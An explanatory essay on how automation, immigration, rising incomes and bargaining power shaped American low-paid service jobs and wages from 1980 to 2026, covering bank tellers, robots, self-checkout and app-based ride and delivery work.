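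A second possibility is that high earners created the demand. Mazzolari and Ragusa (2013), in *Spillovers from high-skill consumption to low-skill labor markets*, note that low-skill Americans increasingly worked in services such as cooking and cleaning, which people can also do for themselves. The pay gap between these services and the rest of the economy shrank. A lawyer whose time becomes more valuable has more reason to pay for a cleaner, and may also work longer hours.

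Autor and Dorn found little evidence in local data that service work grew because high earners and busy graduates bought more services. Top pay and graduates' working hours did grow faster in places with more routine work, as this explanation requires. But service work did not grow more where top pay rose faster, once they allowed for routine work, and it grew less where graduates' hours increased most. Including top pay and graduates' hours in the analysis hardly changed the estimated link between routine work and the growth of service work.

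Other causes played some part. Service work grew more in places with more immigrants, and where the elderly share of the population or women's participation in paid work was rising. It grew less where a rising minimum wage affected many workers. None of these factors explains the link between routine work and the growth of service work.

However, comparing places can't show how much each cause contributed nationally. If richer households all over the country hired more cleaners, every zone would gain service jobs and the comparison would miss the effect. It would also miss some of the effect of computers, since the cheaper goods they make possible in Detroit leave people in Orlando with more to spend on restaurants. The local evidence is strong on where service jobs grew fastest but weaker on why their national share rose by three points.

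### The same pattern in Europe

The economists Maarten Goos and Alan Manning, who had studied Britain, named the pattern job polarisation in 2003. Autor reproduces figures from their later work with Anna Salomons on 16 European Union countries from 1993 to 2010. The share of employment in middle-paid occupations fell by 4.9 to 14.9 percentage points, with the largest fall in Ireland. High-paid occupations gained share in every country. Low-paid occupations gained share in 14 countries, and in the other two they still did better than middle-paid ones.

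Countries with very different unions, minimum wages and taxes all lost middle-paid jobs, so the cause is unlikely to be purely American. Computers are a possible common cause, since all these countries bought the same ones. But the largest fall was three times the smallest, so national conditions must have mattered too. A few economists also dispute whether low-paid service work in the United States grew much before 2000.

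### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers had one of the most routine jobs in America in 1980, and a machine could already do their main task. The first American cash machine opened in 1969, and the country had about 400,000 of them by 2010. Yet the number of tellers grew from roughly 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Tellers usually learn the job in about a month, so it is close to unskilled work, although it is office work rather than a service occupation.

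James Bessen attributed this to the falling cost of running a branch. An average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Banks responded by opening more branches to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. As a result, for every 2,000 urban tellers in 1988, there were about 1,860 in 2004. Without the new branches there would have been about 1,300, so the expansion saved about four-fifths of the urban jobs that the machines would otherwise have removed.

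Looser regulation, as well as cash machines, probably led banks to open the new branches. American states had long restricted where banks could open branches, but they relaxed these rules in the 1980s and 1990s. A federal law of 1994 let banks expand across state lines much more freely. Without those changes, fewer banks might have used the savings from cash machines to open branches, and more tellers might have lost their jobs.

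With less cash to count, tellers spent more time answering questions and promoting loans and credit cards. Banks valued this because a customer who came in to deposit a cheque might also book a mortgage appointment.

Cash machines had taken over one task at the counter and made branches cheaper to run, but teller jobs still depended on customers coming in. Online banking, and later banking by phone, let people pay bills, move money and deposit cheques from home, so they had less reason to visit a branch. Banks began closing branches after the financial crisis of 2008, and by 2023 only about 350,000 tellers remained, well below the number in 1980.

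## 1980–2024: whether demand rose or workers had nowhere else to go

Between 1980 and 2005, employment and pay both rose in low-paid service work, which suggests that demand for it grew. But by 2016, American men without a high-school degree earned about 15 per cent less after inflation than in 1980, and many men with little schooling had stopped working. Service jobs could therefore have multiplied partly because people who lost better work had no better option.

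### Men who left work

In 1964, 97 per cent of American men aged 25 to 54 with no more than a high-school education were working or looking for work, according to a 2016 report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers. By 2015 the figure had fallen to 83 per cent. Among college graduates it fell only from 98 to 94 per cent.

If less-educated men had simply become less willing to work, employers would have had to pay more to attract them. Their pay did not rise accordingly, so demand for their labour probably fell. Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 review of the fall in employment since 1999. They thought industrial robots and imports from China had contributed most, while disability benefits and the growing number of people with prison records had contributed less.

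The 15 per cent fall in pay is harder to interpret, because the group changed. In 1980 it included many capable workers, because leaving school early was common. As more people finished school, those who did not were increasingly people with other disadvantages, or immigrants who had left school abroad. Average pay in the group could therefore fall even if nobody's wage did. This change in the group probably accounts for some of the decline, but it can't easily explain why so many men with a high-school diploma also left work.

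### How much of the change came from automation

*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, is the best-known case against the optimistic view. Acemoglu said in an interview reprinted in Robohub's *Study automation drives income inequality* that automation explains "50 to 70 percent" of the changes in inequality between groups of workers from 1980 to about 2016.

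To get this figure, they divided workers into about 500 groups by sex, age, education, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They then estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over:

task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's wages earned in the industry × the group's concentration in routine jobs there × percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's income due to automation)

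A concentration of 1 means that the group's members do as much routine work as the industry's average worker. Suppose a group of men earns half its wages in car factories and half in hospitals. Automation reduces labour's share of income by 20 per cent in car factories and has no effect in hospitals. If the men's concentration in routine car factory jobs is 1.5, their task displacement is 0.5 × 1.5 × 20, or 15 per cent. A group of graduates who earn a fifth of their wages in car factories, and whose concentration in routine jobs there is 0.5, has a displacement of 0.2 × 0.5 × 20, or 2 per cent.

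Acemoglu and Restrepo compared these figures with each group's change in real hourly pay and found that pay had grown least, or fallen most, where displacement was greatest. Displacement accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the differences between groups. That share does not cover differences within a group, such as the pay gap between two high-school graduates of the same age, sex and background who work for different employers.

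The comparison also measures only relative pay. If automation made goods so cheap that everyone's real wage rose by 5 per cent, the gaps between groups would stay the same and the comparison would miss the gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used a model of the whole economy to estimate the effect on real pay. They estimated that automation had lowered the real wages of men without a high-school degree by 8.8 per cent and those of women without one by 2.3 per cent. The figure for men is more than half of the total fall in their real wages, but these estimates depend on more assumptions than the comparison between groups.

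As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimates, labour's share of an industry's income can fall for reasons other than automation, such as the loss of a union. They therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of the fall predicted by each industry's use of robots, specialised machinery and software. They also allowed for declining union membership and firms' growing market power. The link between displacement and pay remained, so weaker unions alone are unlikely to explain it.

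### Industrial robots

Robots provide a more direct test, because the International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, keeps statistics on how many each industry uses. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated each commuting zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the progress of robotics in each one, so a town of car factories had high exposure and a resort had almost none. The most exposed places had not been doing unusually badly before 1990, which suggests that their later losses did not just continue an earlier decline.

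"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. According to SciTechDaily, American firms added almost exactly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, while European firms added 1.6. The paper's figures are therefore also a rough estimate of the total effect in the United States over those years.

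MIT Sloan estimates that robots had reduced US employment by about 400,000 jobs by 2020. Each robot reduced local employment by about six jobs but national employment by fewer, because goods became cheaper and buyers elsewhere spent the savings on other things. The losses were heaviest among people without a college degree and in routine manual work, according to NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary of an earlier version of the research.

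This can be true even though Autor and Dorn found that places with a lot of routine work gained more service jobs after 1980, because the two studies count different people. Autor and Dorn mostly looked at the jobs held by workers without college, whereas the robot study also included people who had no job. If a town loses a factory, and some of the factory's workers become cleaners while others stop working, the town contributes to both results.

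The robot study is good evidence that displacement can outweigh the productivity effect, at least in the places studied. But a 0.42 per cent fall in wages is tiny compared with the 15 per cent fall for men without a high-school degree, and there were too few robots to cause much of the larger fall. The broader claim depends on a wider, less direct measure of automation that includes software and other machinery.

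### A shortage of graduates

Less-educated workers can also fall behind because graduates become scarce. The economist Lawrence Katz calls this a race between education and technology. In Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, output depends on skilled and unskilled workers who can partly replace each other. This leads to a simple rule for the extra pay that graduates earn, known as the college premium:

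growth of the college premium = (growth of relative demand for graduates − growth of their relative supply) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of worker. Suppose σ is 2 and technology raises relative demand for graduates by 3 per cent a year. If their relative supply also grows by 3 per cent a year, the premium stays the same. If supply growth slows to 2 per cent, the premium rises by 0.5 per cent a year, even though technology is changing no faster.

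Average schooling in America rose by almost 0.8 years per decade from the generation born in 1876 to the one born in 1951, but by only 0.27 years per decade from then to the generation born in 1993. Meanwhile, computers were increasing demand for graduates, especially in the 1980s and 1990s, and the wage premium for graduates rose.

Katz calculates that the growing rewards for education explain 75 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 per cent of the rise between 2000 and 2023. The college premium has been flat since 2015, although his model predicts a continued rise. The race between education and technology explains a widening pay gap more easily than a fall in real pay, since technology that makes graduates more productive usually also helps the people who work alongside them.

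### Richer households and immigration

Comin, Danieli and Mestieri (2020) give a more favourable account of the growth in low-paid jobs in *Income-driven Labor Market Polarization*. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services such as health care and restaurant meals, and a smaller share on goods such as food to cook at home. The industries that gain tend to employ many highly paid and many low-paid people. A hospital, for example, needs surgeons and cleaners but few machine operators. Economic growth would then create jobs at both ends of the pay scale even if no machine replaced anyone.

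Suppose a household earning $40,000 spends $2,000 a year on restaurants and cleaning, while one earning $80,000 spends $6,000. If every household moves from the lower income to the higher one, total income doubles but spending on these services triples. Comin and colleagues built a model in which spending shifts this way as incomes rise, and they attributed most of the growth in low-paid occupations' share of all wages between 1980 and 2016 to that shift.

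Autor and Dorn found little support for the idea that busy, highly paid professionals hire cleaners to save time. A nationwide rise in incomes is a different explanation for the growth of service work, and it would hardly show up in their comparison of local areas. But the years before 1980 don't fit this explanation well. Family incomes roughly doubled between 1950 and 1980, yet service occupations' share of working hours fell slightly. Part of that fall came from domestic servants leaving for better jobs. Even so, rising income doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make service work grow.

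Automation can itself raise demand for services through the productivity effect. Machines that make goods cheaper are one reason households have more to spend on restaurants.

Immigration mainly affects the supply of labour. If more people are willing to clean houses at the going wage, the price of cleaning falls, households buy more of it and the number of cleaners rises without an increase in demand. The economist Patricia Cortes found in 2008 that a 10 per cent increase in low-skilled immigrants' share of a city's workforce lowered the price of services such as housekeeping and gardening by about 2 per cent. Immigration therefore helps explain why service work grew, and Autor and Dorn found more growth where more immigrants had settled.

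A larger supply of workers explains pay less well. It should have lowered wages in service jobs, but these rose in the late 1990s, when immigration was high, so demand must have grown even faster than supply. In a 2016 review, the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that immigration had little long-run effect on wages overall. The people most likely to lose were earlier immigrants and Americans who had not finished high school, so immigration may have contributed to the fall in pay for men without a high school education.

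### When service jobs and service pay grew

*Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality* (Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz, 2013) looked at 1980 to 2005 year by year and found that service occupations' pay and share of employment rose mostly at different times. Almost all of the rise in pay came in the second half of the 1990s, while their share of employment was flat. Most of the growth in their share came after 2000, when their pay was falling. The averages for the whole period don't show this timing and suggest that demand for service work grew steadily throughout.

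| Period | Service occupations' share of jobs | Real pay in service occupations | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Flat, while total employment grew quickly | Rose | Demand rose |
| 2000–2007 | Rose | Fell | More workers competed for the jobs |

Mishel and colleagues regard this as a contradiction of Autor and Dorn, since higher demand should have raised both employment and pay. It does undermine the idea that demand for service work grew steadily for 25 years. But in Autor and Dorn's model, people displaced from routine work also move into services, which could well lower pay. Factories cut nearly 6 million jobs between 2000 and 2010, partly because of competition from China. These losses fit Autor's hunch that displaced workers were competing for low-paid work.

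Estimates of growth in service pay also depend on the years chosen. Between 1979 and 2007, service pay rose by 3.9 per cent after inflation, half the 7.8 per cent rise in median pay, while pay at the 10th percentile fell by 0.9 per cent. Autor and Dorn reported stronger growth in service pay because they used census data, different dates and, for their main pay figures, only workers without a college education. Neither set of figures shows low-paid workers keeping up with the economy as a whole.

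Mishel and colleagues also doubt that changes in the mix of jobs can explain much about wages. Changes in an occupation's share of employment accounted for at most about 1 per cent of the differences in wage growth between occupations in each of the three decades they studied. Among men, differences between detailed occupations explained a third of the increase in wage inequality from 1989 to 2000 and only 17 per cent from 2000 to 2007. Most of the increase was therefore among people doing the same kind of job, such as waiters in different restaurants.

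These results are strong evidence that the number of service jobs is a poor measure of how unskilled workers are faring, but they are a weaker argument against automation in general. A machine can change the tasks and pay of some people in an occupation but not others, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates do not depend on which occupations grew.

### Bargaining power

Mishel and Shierholz worked at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the labour movement. Its economists have long argued that policy harmed low-paid workers more than technology did. The institute's *Identifying the policy levers* argues that government and corporate decisions weakened workers' ability to bargain or to leave for a better employer, and that low- and middle-wage workers suffered most.

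The rules clearly changed. The federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 until 1990, while inflation cut its value by almost a third. Union membership fell from 20 per cent of employees in 1983 to about 10 per cent in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The timing also fits, since Mishel and colleagues cite research showing that wage inequality grew most between 1979 and 1982, before most offices had a personal computer.

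Bivens and Zipperer (2024) add a more fundamental objection in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*. Economists usually infer demand from wages and employment, as in the table above. This assumes that employers compete so hard for staff that pay reflects what each worker is worth to them. If employers can hold pay below that level, wages can rise or fall while demand stays the same.

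Suppose a cleaning company has ten cleaners on $12 an hour, and each brings in $18 an hour. To attract an eleventh, it would have to offer $12.80 and give the other ten the same rise. The new cleaner would cost $12.80 plus ten times 80 cents, or $20.80 an hour, so the company does not hire her. If the government then sets a minimum wage of $13, the company has to pay this to everyone anyway, so an eleventh cleaner costs only $13 and is worth hiring. Pay and employment both rise, even though a cleaner is worth no more to the company than before.

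Pay can also fall because the minimum wage loses value or a union disappears, even if no machine is introduced and the work is worth as much as before. This makes it harder to tell from wages alone whether demand for unskilled labour fell after 1980. The fall in men's employment is less ambiguous evidence, because if pay had fallen only for these reasons, employers would have been making an easy profit on each worker and would hardly have wanted fewer of them.

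Bivens and Zipperer treat the late 1990s as a test of whether technology was the main threat to workers. Pay grew strongly, even for low-paid workers, while the internet was spreading and productivity was growing faster than at any time in decades. Unemployment had fallen to about 4 per cent, so employers had to compete for staff. The government had also raised the minimum wage in 1996 and 1997.

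This is good evidence that low unemployment can protect workers from rapid technological change, but weaker evidence that automation does no harm. Productivity grows quickly when new technology saves a lot of money, and Acemoglu and Restrepo would also expect workers to do well in that case. They worry most about machines that replace people but save little money. If such machines spread, this would coincide with slow productivity growth, which the United States had for most of the period after 1980.

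| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Which groups lost most; the decline of middle-paid jobs in many countries | The rise in low-end pay in the late 1990s |
| Richer households | Nationwide growth of restaurants, health care and similar services | The fall in service work's share from 1950 to 1980 |
| Immigration | Growth of service jobs without much growth in pay | The rise in service pay in the late 1990s |
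| Policy and bargaining power | The timing of changes in pay | Why middle-paid jobs declined in countries with very different labour laws |

Technology seems to explain more than bargaining power does about which jobs declined, but less about what the remaining jobs paid. All 16 European countries in Goos, Manning and Salomons's study lost middle-paid jobs, despite differences in their unions and minimum wages. But a Danish cleaner covered by a strong union agreement earns far more than an American cleaner doing similar work with similar equipment.

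### Service jobs stop growing

The growth in low-paid service work did not last, whatever its cause. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025), a later version of the study of job shares since 1880, concludes that the American labour market is no longer polarising. From 2000 to 2010, low-paid and high-paid occupations both gained share at the expense of middle-paid ones. Between 2016 and 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about 2 percentage points, and high-paid ones gained slightly more than 4.

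Deming and colleagues divide service work into health support, security, food service, cleaning and personal care. All five stopped growing as a share of jobs in the early 2010s. Food service and personal care then fell sharply during the 2020 pandemic and had only partly recovered by 2024. Apart from health support, these occupations had roughly the same share of jobs in 2024 as twenty years earlier.

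Health support, which includes home health aides, is different partly because an ageing population needs more help with washing, dressing and getting out of bed, and public programmes pay for much of it. A family whose income falls may stop going to restaurants, but it can't as easily stop looking after a grandmother who has had a stroke. No machine in general use could do most of this work.

Service jobs had grown fast enough to absorb many people who lost other work, but after 2010 most kinds no longer grew that fast. This does not necessarily mean that demand for service workers fell, since the workforce was growing.

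### Higher pay at the bottom

Deming and colleagues think the growing scarcity and cost of low-paid workers was a more immediate cause than technology. They rely on *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), in which David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew studied wages after the pandemic. Restaurants, hotels and warehouses were all trying to hire at once, and low-paid workers got larger pay rises than anyone else. By the time of the study, these rises had reversed about a third of the post-1980 increase in the gap between high and low wages.

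Young workers without a college education gained most, and they also changed jobs more often. Wages at the bottom grew fastest in states where employers had the most difficulty finding staff. Autor, Dube and McGrew conclude that competition between employers had increased. A waiter who could easily get a warehouse job no longer had to accept a low wage, and restaurants that paid badly lost staff to better-paying ones.

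This supports the Economic Policy Institute's view that pay depends heavily on whether workers can leave. It also means that the decline in low-paid jobs does not necessarily show a fall in demand for unskilled labour, in the sense used here. If workers find something better, as domestic servants did in the 1940s, pay rises and employers hire fewer people, but those employers would still buy as many hours at the old wage.

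The explanation works much better for the years after 2020 than for the early 2010s, when service jobs first stopped gaining share. Unemployment was still high then, and Bivens and Zipperer describe employers in the middle of the decade as overwhelmed with applications. Some companies used software that automatically rejected anyone who had been out of work for six months, which they would hardly have done if workers had been scarce. Weak spending after the financial crisis more likely caused the initial slowdown, with higher pay becoming important later in the decade.

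### Fewer shop workers

Scarcity is also a poor explanation for the fall in retail sales jobs. These made up about 7.5 per cent of American employment from 2003 to 2013, but only 5.7 per cent in 2023, when there were 850,000 fewer of them. The share fell by about a quarter but the number of workers by only roughly a tenth, because total employment was growing.

Online shopping replaced much of the work of shop staff. It grew from 7 per cent of retail sales in 2015 to 15.6 per cent in early 2024. Online retailers need people to pack and deliver orders, but not to greet customers or find them a larger size. Output per hour in retail was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year, compared with an average of about 2 per cent across the economy. Deming and colleagues compare this with manufacturing half a century earlier, when productivity also rose quickly while jobs disappeared.

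AI may have contributed to the decline, because online retailers had been using it since at least the mid-2010s to recommend products, set prices and predict what each warehouse should stock. This is difficult to prove. Online shops would probably have taken business from physical ones anyway, since they have more choice and lower rents, and we can't tell from the figures how much of the decline came from better predictions.

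### Why self-checkout saves so little

Self-checkout replaced shop workers differently from online shopping and saved much less. Suppose a supermarket installs kiosks that take over 60 hours of cashiers' work a day. It needs attendants for 16 hours a day, so it pays for 44 fewer hours of work. The kiosks cost $250 a day to buy and maintain, and extra theft costs another $350.

| Hourly pay | Wages saved per day | Cost of kiosks and theft | Net saving |
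|---|---|---|---|
| $13 | $572 | $600 | −$28 |
| $16 | $704 | $600 | $104 |
| $20 | $880 | $600 | $280 |

At a wage of $16 an hour, the store saves $104 a day. If it passed all of this on to customers, and they spent it on things made only by labour at the same wage, their spending would create 6.5 hours of work, compared with the 44 hours the kiosks have removed. If the machines had cost almost nothing and nobody had stolen anything, the saving would have paid for all 44 hours. The productivity effect would then have been almost seven times as large, with no change in the displacement effect.

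Productivity statistics can make a self-checkout machine look better than it is because they don't count the time customers spend scanning their own shopping. The store records the same sales with fewer paid hours, so its output per hour rises even if each basket takes just as long to scan as before.

Pay also determines whether the store buys the kiosks. They lose money when wages are below about $13.64 an hour and become steadily more attractive as wages rise above that. Scarce and well-paid workers can therefore lead to automation, just as the high earnings of handloom weavers helped to bring in the power loom. Deming and colleagues mention this possibility for self-checkout but do not test it.

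If this is right, the effect may outlast the shortage of workers. Once the store has paid for the kiosks, its only remaining costs for them are repairs, theft and attendants, so it may keep using the kiosks even if pay falls back to $13. It would then want fewer cashiers than before at the same wage, which is a real fall in demand.

### The labour market up to 2026

The number of cashiers was still falling in 2025, according to official figures. By then, their median pay was more than twice the federal minimum wage, which has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, so in most places employers were paying what they needed to attract staff or what state law required.

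Low-paid workers have since lost some of the bargaining power they gained after the pandemic. The official unemployment rate rose from 3.4 per cent in April 2023 to between 4 and 5 per cent in 2025. By mid-2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's wage tracker showed pay growing more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid, the reverse of the pattern in 2022. In 2026 the Economic Policy Institute reported that unemployment had risen over the previous three years among young people without a college education as well as among young graduates.

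A shortage of workers therefore no longer explains the weak growth of low-paid jobs as well as it did in 2022. If employers cut back only because workers were expensive, they should hire more as pay growth slows. If the number of cashiers and shop assistants keeps falling anyway, that will be better evidence that demand for their work has declined.

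## 2009–2026: apps, navigation software and the growth of on-demand services

While American shops were cutting staff, a new group of low-paid workers began finding jobs through on-demand services, in which customers order rides, deliveries and errands on an app and workers are paid per job. Uber, the best-known ride-hailing company, started in San Francisco in 2009, and delivery companies such as DoorDash followed within a few years. Their software took over much of the planning that driving for hire used to involve, including finding the route, which had taken drivers longest to learn. Far more people were then able to do the work and took it up, though most did it only occasionally.

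### What software does in a ride or a delivery

| Task | Before the apps | With an app |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a customer | Driver cruises or waits at a rank, or a dispatcher takes phone calls | Software offers the job to someone nearby |
| Choosing the route | Driver knows the streets | Navigation software gives directions |
| Setting the price | City fixes the taxi fare, restaurant sets a delivery charge | Software sets the price, often according to demand |
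| Taking payment | Driver handles cash and cards | App charges the customer's card |
| Supervision | Manager at the taxi firm or restaurant | Location tracking, customer ratings and suspension from the app |
| Driving, parking, carrying, dealing with people | Driver or courier | Driver or courier |

A courier still has to wait for the order, find somewhere to leave the bike, work out which entrance to use and carry the food upstairs without spilling it. Most adults can do these manual tasks easily, but they are hard to program. Ride-hailing services also still need human drivers, except where driverless taxis operate.

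Route-finding was different because it took study. London's black-cab drivers have to memorise about 25,000 streets, which usually takes three or four years. An Uber driver in London needs a private hire licence, but not the years of study.

Automatic supervision also made it easier to take people on. A taxi firm that lent out its cars wanted to know who was driving them. An app company can see where each driver is and read a rating after every trip, so it can let a stranger start work after a background check, without an interview. It costs the company almost nothing if that person works only two hours a week.

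### Why each order costs less

Taxi drivers used to spend much of their time looking for passengers. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026), a study of Lyft drivers, uses the utilisation rate, the share of working hours a driver spends with a passenger in the car, as one of its main measures. Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger found in 2016 that Uber drivers in Los Angeles had a passenger for about 64 per cent of the miles they drove, against 41 per cent for taxi drivers.

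Suppose a driver needs to take in $20 an hour and the average ride lasts 20 minutes. If she has a passenger 40 per cent of the time, she completes 1.2 rides an hour and needs $16.67 for each. At 60 per cent, she completes 1.8 rides and needs only $11.11. The ride costs a third less, although she drives no faster.

Deliveries become cheaper because restaurants can share couriers. If a restaurant gets one delivery order an hour and pays a courier $15 an hour, each delivery costs $15. Five such restaurants together get five orders an hour. If a courier can make three deliveries an hour, two couriers are enough, and the cost falls to $6 a delivery. Many small restaurants had never offered delivery because they could not keep a courier busy.

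Cheaper rides and deliveries attract new customers, an example of the productivity effect. Many of these customers previously drove themselves or collected their own food. Delivery apps therefore move work from unpaid customers to paid couriers, the opposite of what self-checkout does.

### The expertise framework

Navigation software also made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets much less valuable. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation on a job depends on which tasks it removes. Removing the harder tasks lets more people do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls relative to other jobs. Removing the easier tasks leaves work that requires more knowledge, so pay rises and employment falls.

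In their model, workers and tasks each have a level of expertise. A worker can do any task up to her level and none above it. Each job combines tasks from different levels, and whoever holds it must be able to do all the tasks that machines do not. Every job includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anybody can do but machines cannot.

Suppose the hardest task in a job requires expertise of 60 on a scale of 100. If machines can do everything up to level 40, the worker still needs that expertise, but she has help with the easier tasks and produces more, so her pay rises. When machines reach level 60, only generic tasks are left. Anyone can then do the job, so newcomers arrive and pay drops at once to the level of other unskilled work. Automation can therefore benefit the people in an occupation for years before it suddenly harms them.

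The model assumes that the price elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is always above one, which was not true of textiles and steel once their markets had matured. The last step of the argument also fails if machines can do the generic tasks.

### Measuring expertise by counting words

To test the idea, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to estimate how much expertise each of thousands of tasks required. Specialists tend to use words that are rare in ordinary writing and cluster in one subject, so a task whose description contains such words probably requires specialised knowledge.

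Their source for word frequencies is a guide for teachers based on 60,000 samples of school and college texts. It gives each word a score:

word score = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

U is the number of times a word appears per million words, reduced if it appears in only a few subjects. The score is logarithmic, so "luminance", at 30.5, is about a thousand times rarer than "color", at 61. Autor and Thompson subtract the score from 100 so that rarer words count as more expert. They then average the results across the words in each task and across the tasks in each occupation.

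The method makes some odd mistakes. "Mop" is a rare word in schoolbooks, so mopping looked like specialist work until the scores were corrected using a list of words that ten-year-olds know. Managers score too low because their job descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Overall, though, higher scores go with higher pay. In 2018, an occupation one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 31 per cent more. Among occupations of the same broad type whose workers had similar schooling, the difference was about 12 per cent.

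The study covers 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. Autor and Thompson compared the tasks listed in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those listed in 2018 in its successor, an online database called O*NET. The two sources rarely use the same wording, so the researchers used a language model to convert each task into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted tasks with similar numbers as the same. File clerks, for example, stopped punching data onto cards and started entering it into computers.

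| Change in an occupation | Associated change in pay | Associated change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

When an occupation gains tasks, it tends to have higher pay and more jobs, which is consistent with growing demand for its workers. When it requires more expertise, it tends to have higher pay but fewer jobs, which is consistent with fewer people being able to do the work. These results support the framework, but changes in expertise alone account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth between occupations and 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth.

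To study the effect of computers specifically, Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all of its routine tasks after 1977. Pay rose where this calculation predicted a gain in expertise and fell, relative to other occupations, where it predicted a loss. They found no clear effect on employment until they removed four occupations that had shrunk sharply, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They had already left out typists and bank tellers, because every task in those jobs counted as routine. The employment result therefore applies to jobs in which a good deal of work remained for people, unlike those of telephone operators and typists.

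### Inventory clerks and taxi drivers

Stock and inventory clerks used to check goods against records, work out prices and compile inventories. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson explain that handheld scanners and stock-control software took over this work, leaving the clerks mainly counting and shelving. Accounting clerks also lost many routine tasks to computers, but their remaining work was mostly solving problems in the accounts.

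| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1,480,000 (+175%) | $14.30 | $12.43 (−13%) |
| Accounting clerks | 1,620,000 | 1,110,000 (−32%) | $13.07 | $18.17 (+39%) |

The inventory clerks fit the framework well. Over the same period, employment in other occupations grew by about half and real pay by about a fifth. Relative to those occupations, the number of clerks rose by about 85 per cent and their pay fell by about 28 per cent. This combination suggests that many more people were competing for the jobs. Some of the fall in average pay may come from newcomers who would have earned little in any job, but Autor and Thompson could not reliably separate this from lower pay for people doing the same work.

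Taxi drivers are a better-known example, but published figures for them conflict. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), a report on a talk by Autor, states that their number grew by 249 per cent from 2000 to 2020. In lecture slides also called *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) give 209 per cent from 2000 to 2018. The published paper uses the clerks as its main example and does not resolve the discrepancy.

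The labels on the chart in the slides appear to show growth in the number of drivers since 1980, which was 40 per cent by 2000 and 249 per cent by 2018. For every 100 drivers in 1980 there were therefore 140 in 2000 and 349 in 2018, an increase of about 149 per cent between 2000 and 2018. The difference between the two labels, 209, is a percentage of the number of drivers in 1980. Employment in other occupations grew by only about 5 per cent from 2000 to 2018.

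In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson describes the result of satellite navigation as "lower wages, but many more drivers". According to the slides, however, taxi drivers' real hourly pay rose by about 4 per cent between 2000 and 2018, only slightly less than the 6 per cent or so in other occupations. If the number of people able to drive a taxi had grown and nothing else had changed, drivers' pay should have fallen much further behind. Demand for drivers must have grown strongly too, probably because rides had become cheaper and easier to order.

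Legal barriers to driving passengers fell along with the need to know the streets. Many cities limited the number of taxis, and in New York the right to operate one sold for more than $1 million at its peak in 2014. Uber and its competitors mostly operated outside these limits. Some of the new drivers could have worked as taxi drivers in 2005 if their city had allowed more taxis.

Autor and Thompson treat a fall in the expertise an occupation requires as an increase in its supply of workers. People with little training can then take jobs that were closed to them, so employers can meet demand for rides or stock-keeping with unskilled labour. American factories had done the same when they divided up the shoemaker's craft.

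### Warehouses and delivery vans

Online shopping created many more regular jobs than the delivery apps did. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American warehouses employed about 630,000 people in 2010 and about 1.9 million at their peak in 2022. Employment in parcel and courier companies grew from about half a million to over a million over the same years. Together the two industries added around 1.8 million jobs, about twice the number of retail sales jobs lost between 2013 and 2023.

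The comparison is rough, because warehouses also supply ordinary shops and some of their staff are managers and engineers. A shop assistant in a small town may live hours from the nearest warehouse. But most of the new jobs took little training. A scanner shows workers which shelf to go to and what to pick up. A man who worked undercover at Amazon in 2013 said, "we are machines, we are robots".

Autor and Thompson's figures showing low pay for inventory clerks stop in 2018, so they may not describe these jobs today. That year Amazon raised its minimum starting pay in the United States to $15 an hour, about twice the federal minimum wage. Competition for staff after the pandemic pushed pay up further. Employment and pay rose together for several years, which is good evidence that demand for these workers was growing. Warehouse employment has gradually fallen since 2022, as online shopping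 has grown more slowly and companies have installed more robots.

### How many people work through apps

Surveys undercount app workers because many people do not think of a few deliveries as a job. The best American figures come from the tax forms that companies file for the people they pay. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) used these forms to count everyone who earned money from more than 90 online platforms. The number rose from 1.9 million people in 2019 to between 5.6 and 5.8 million in 2023. Nearly all worked in rides or deliveries.

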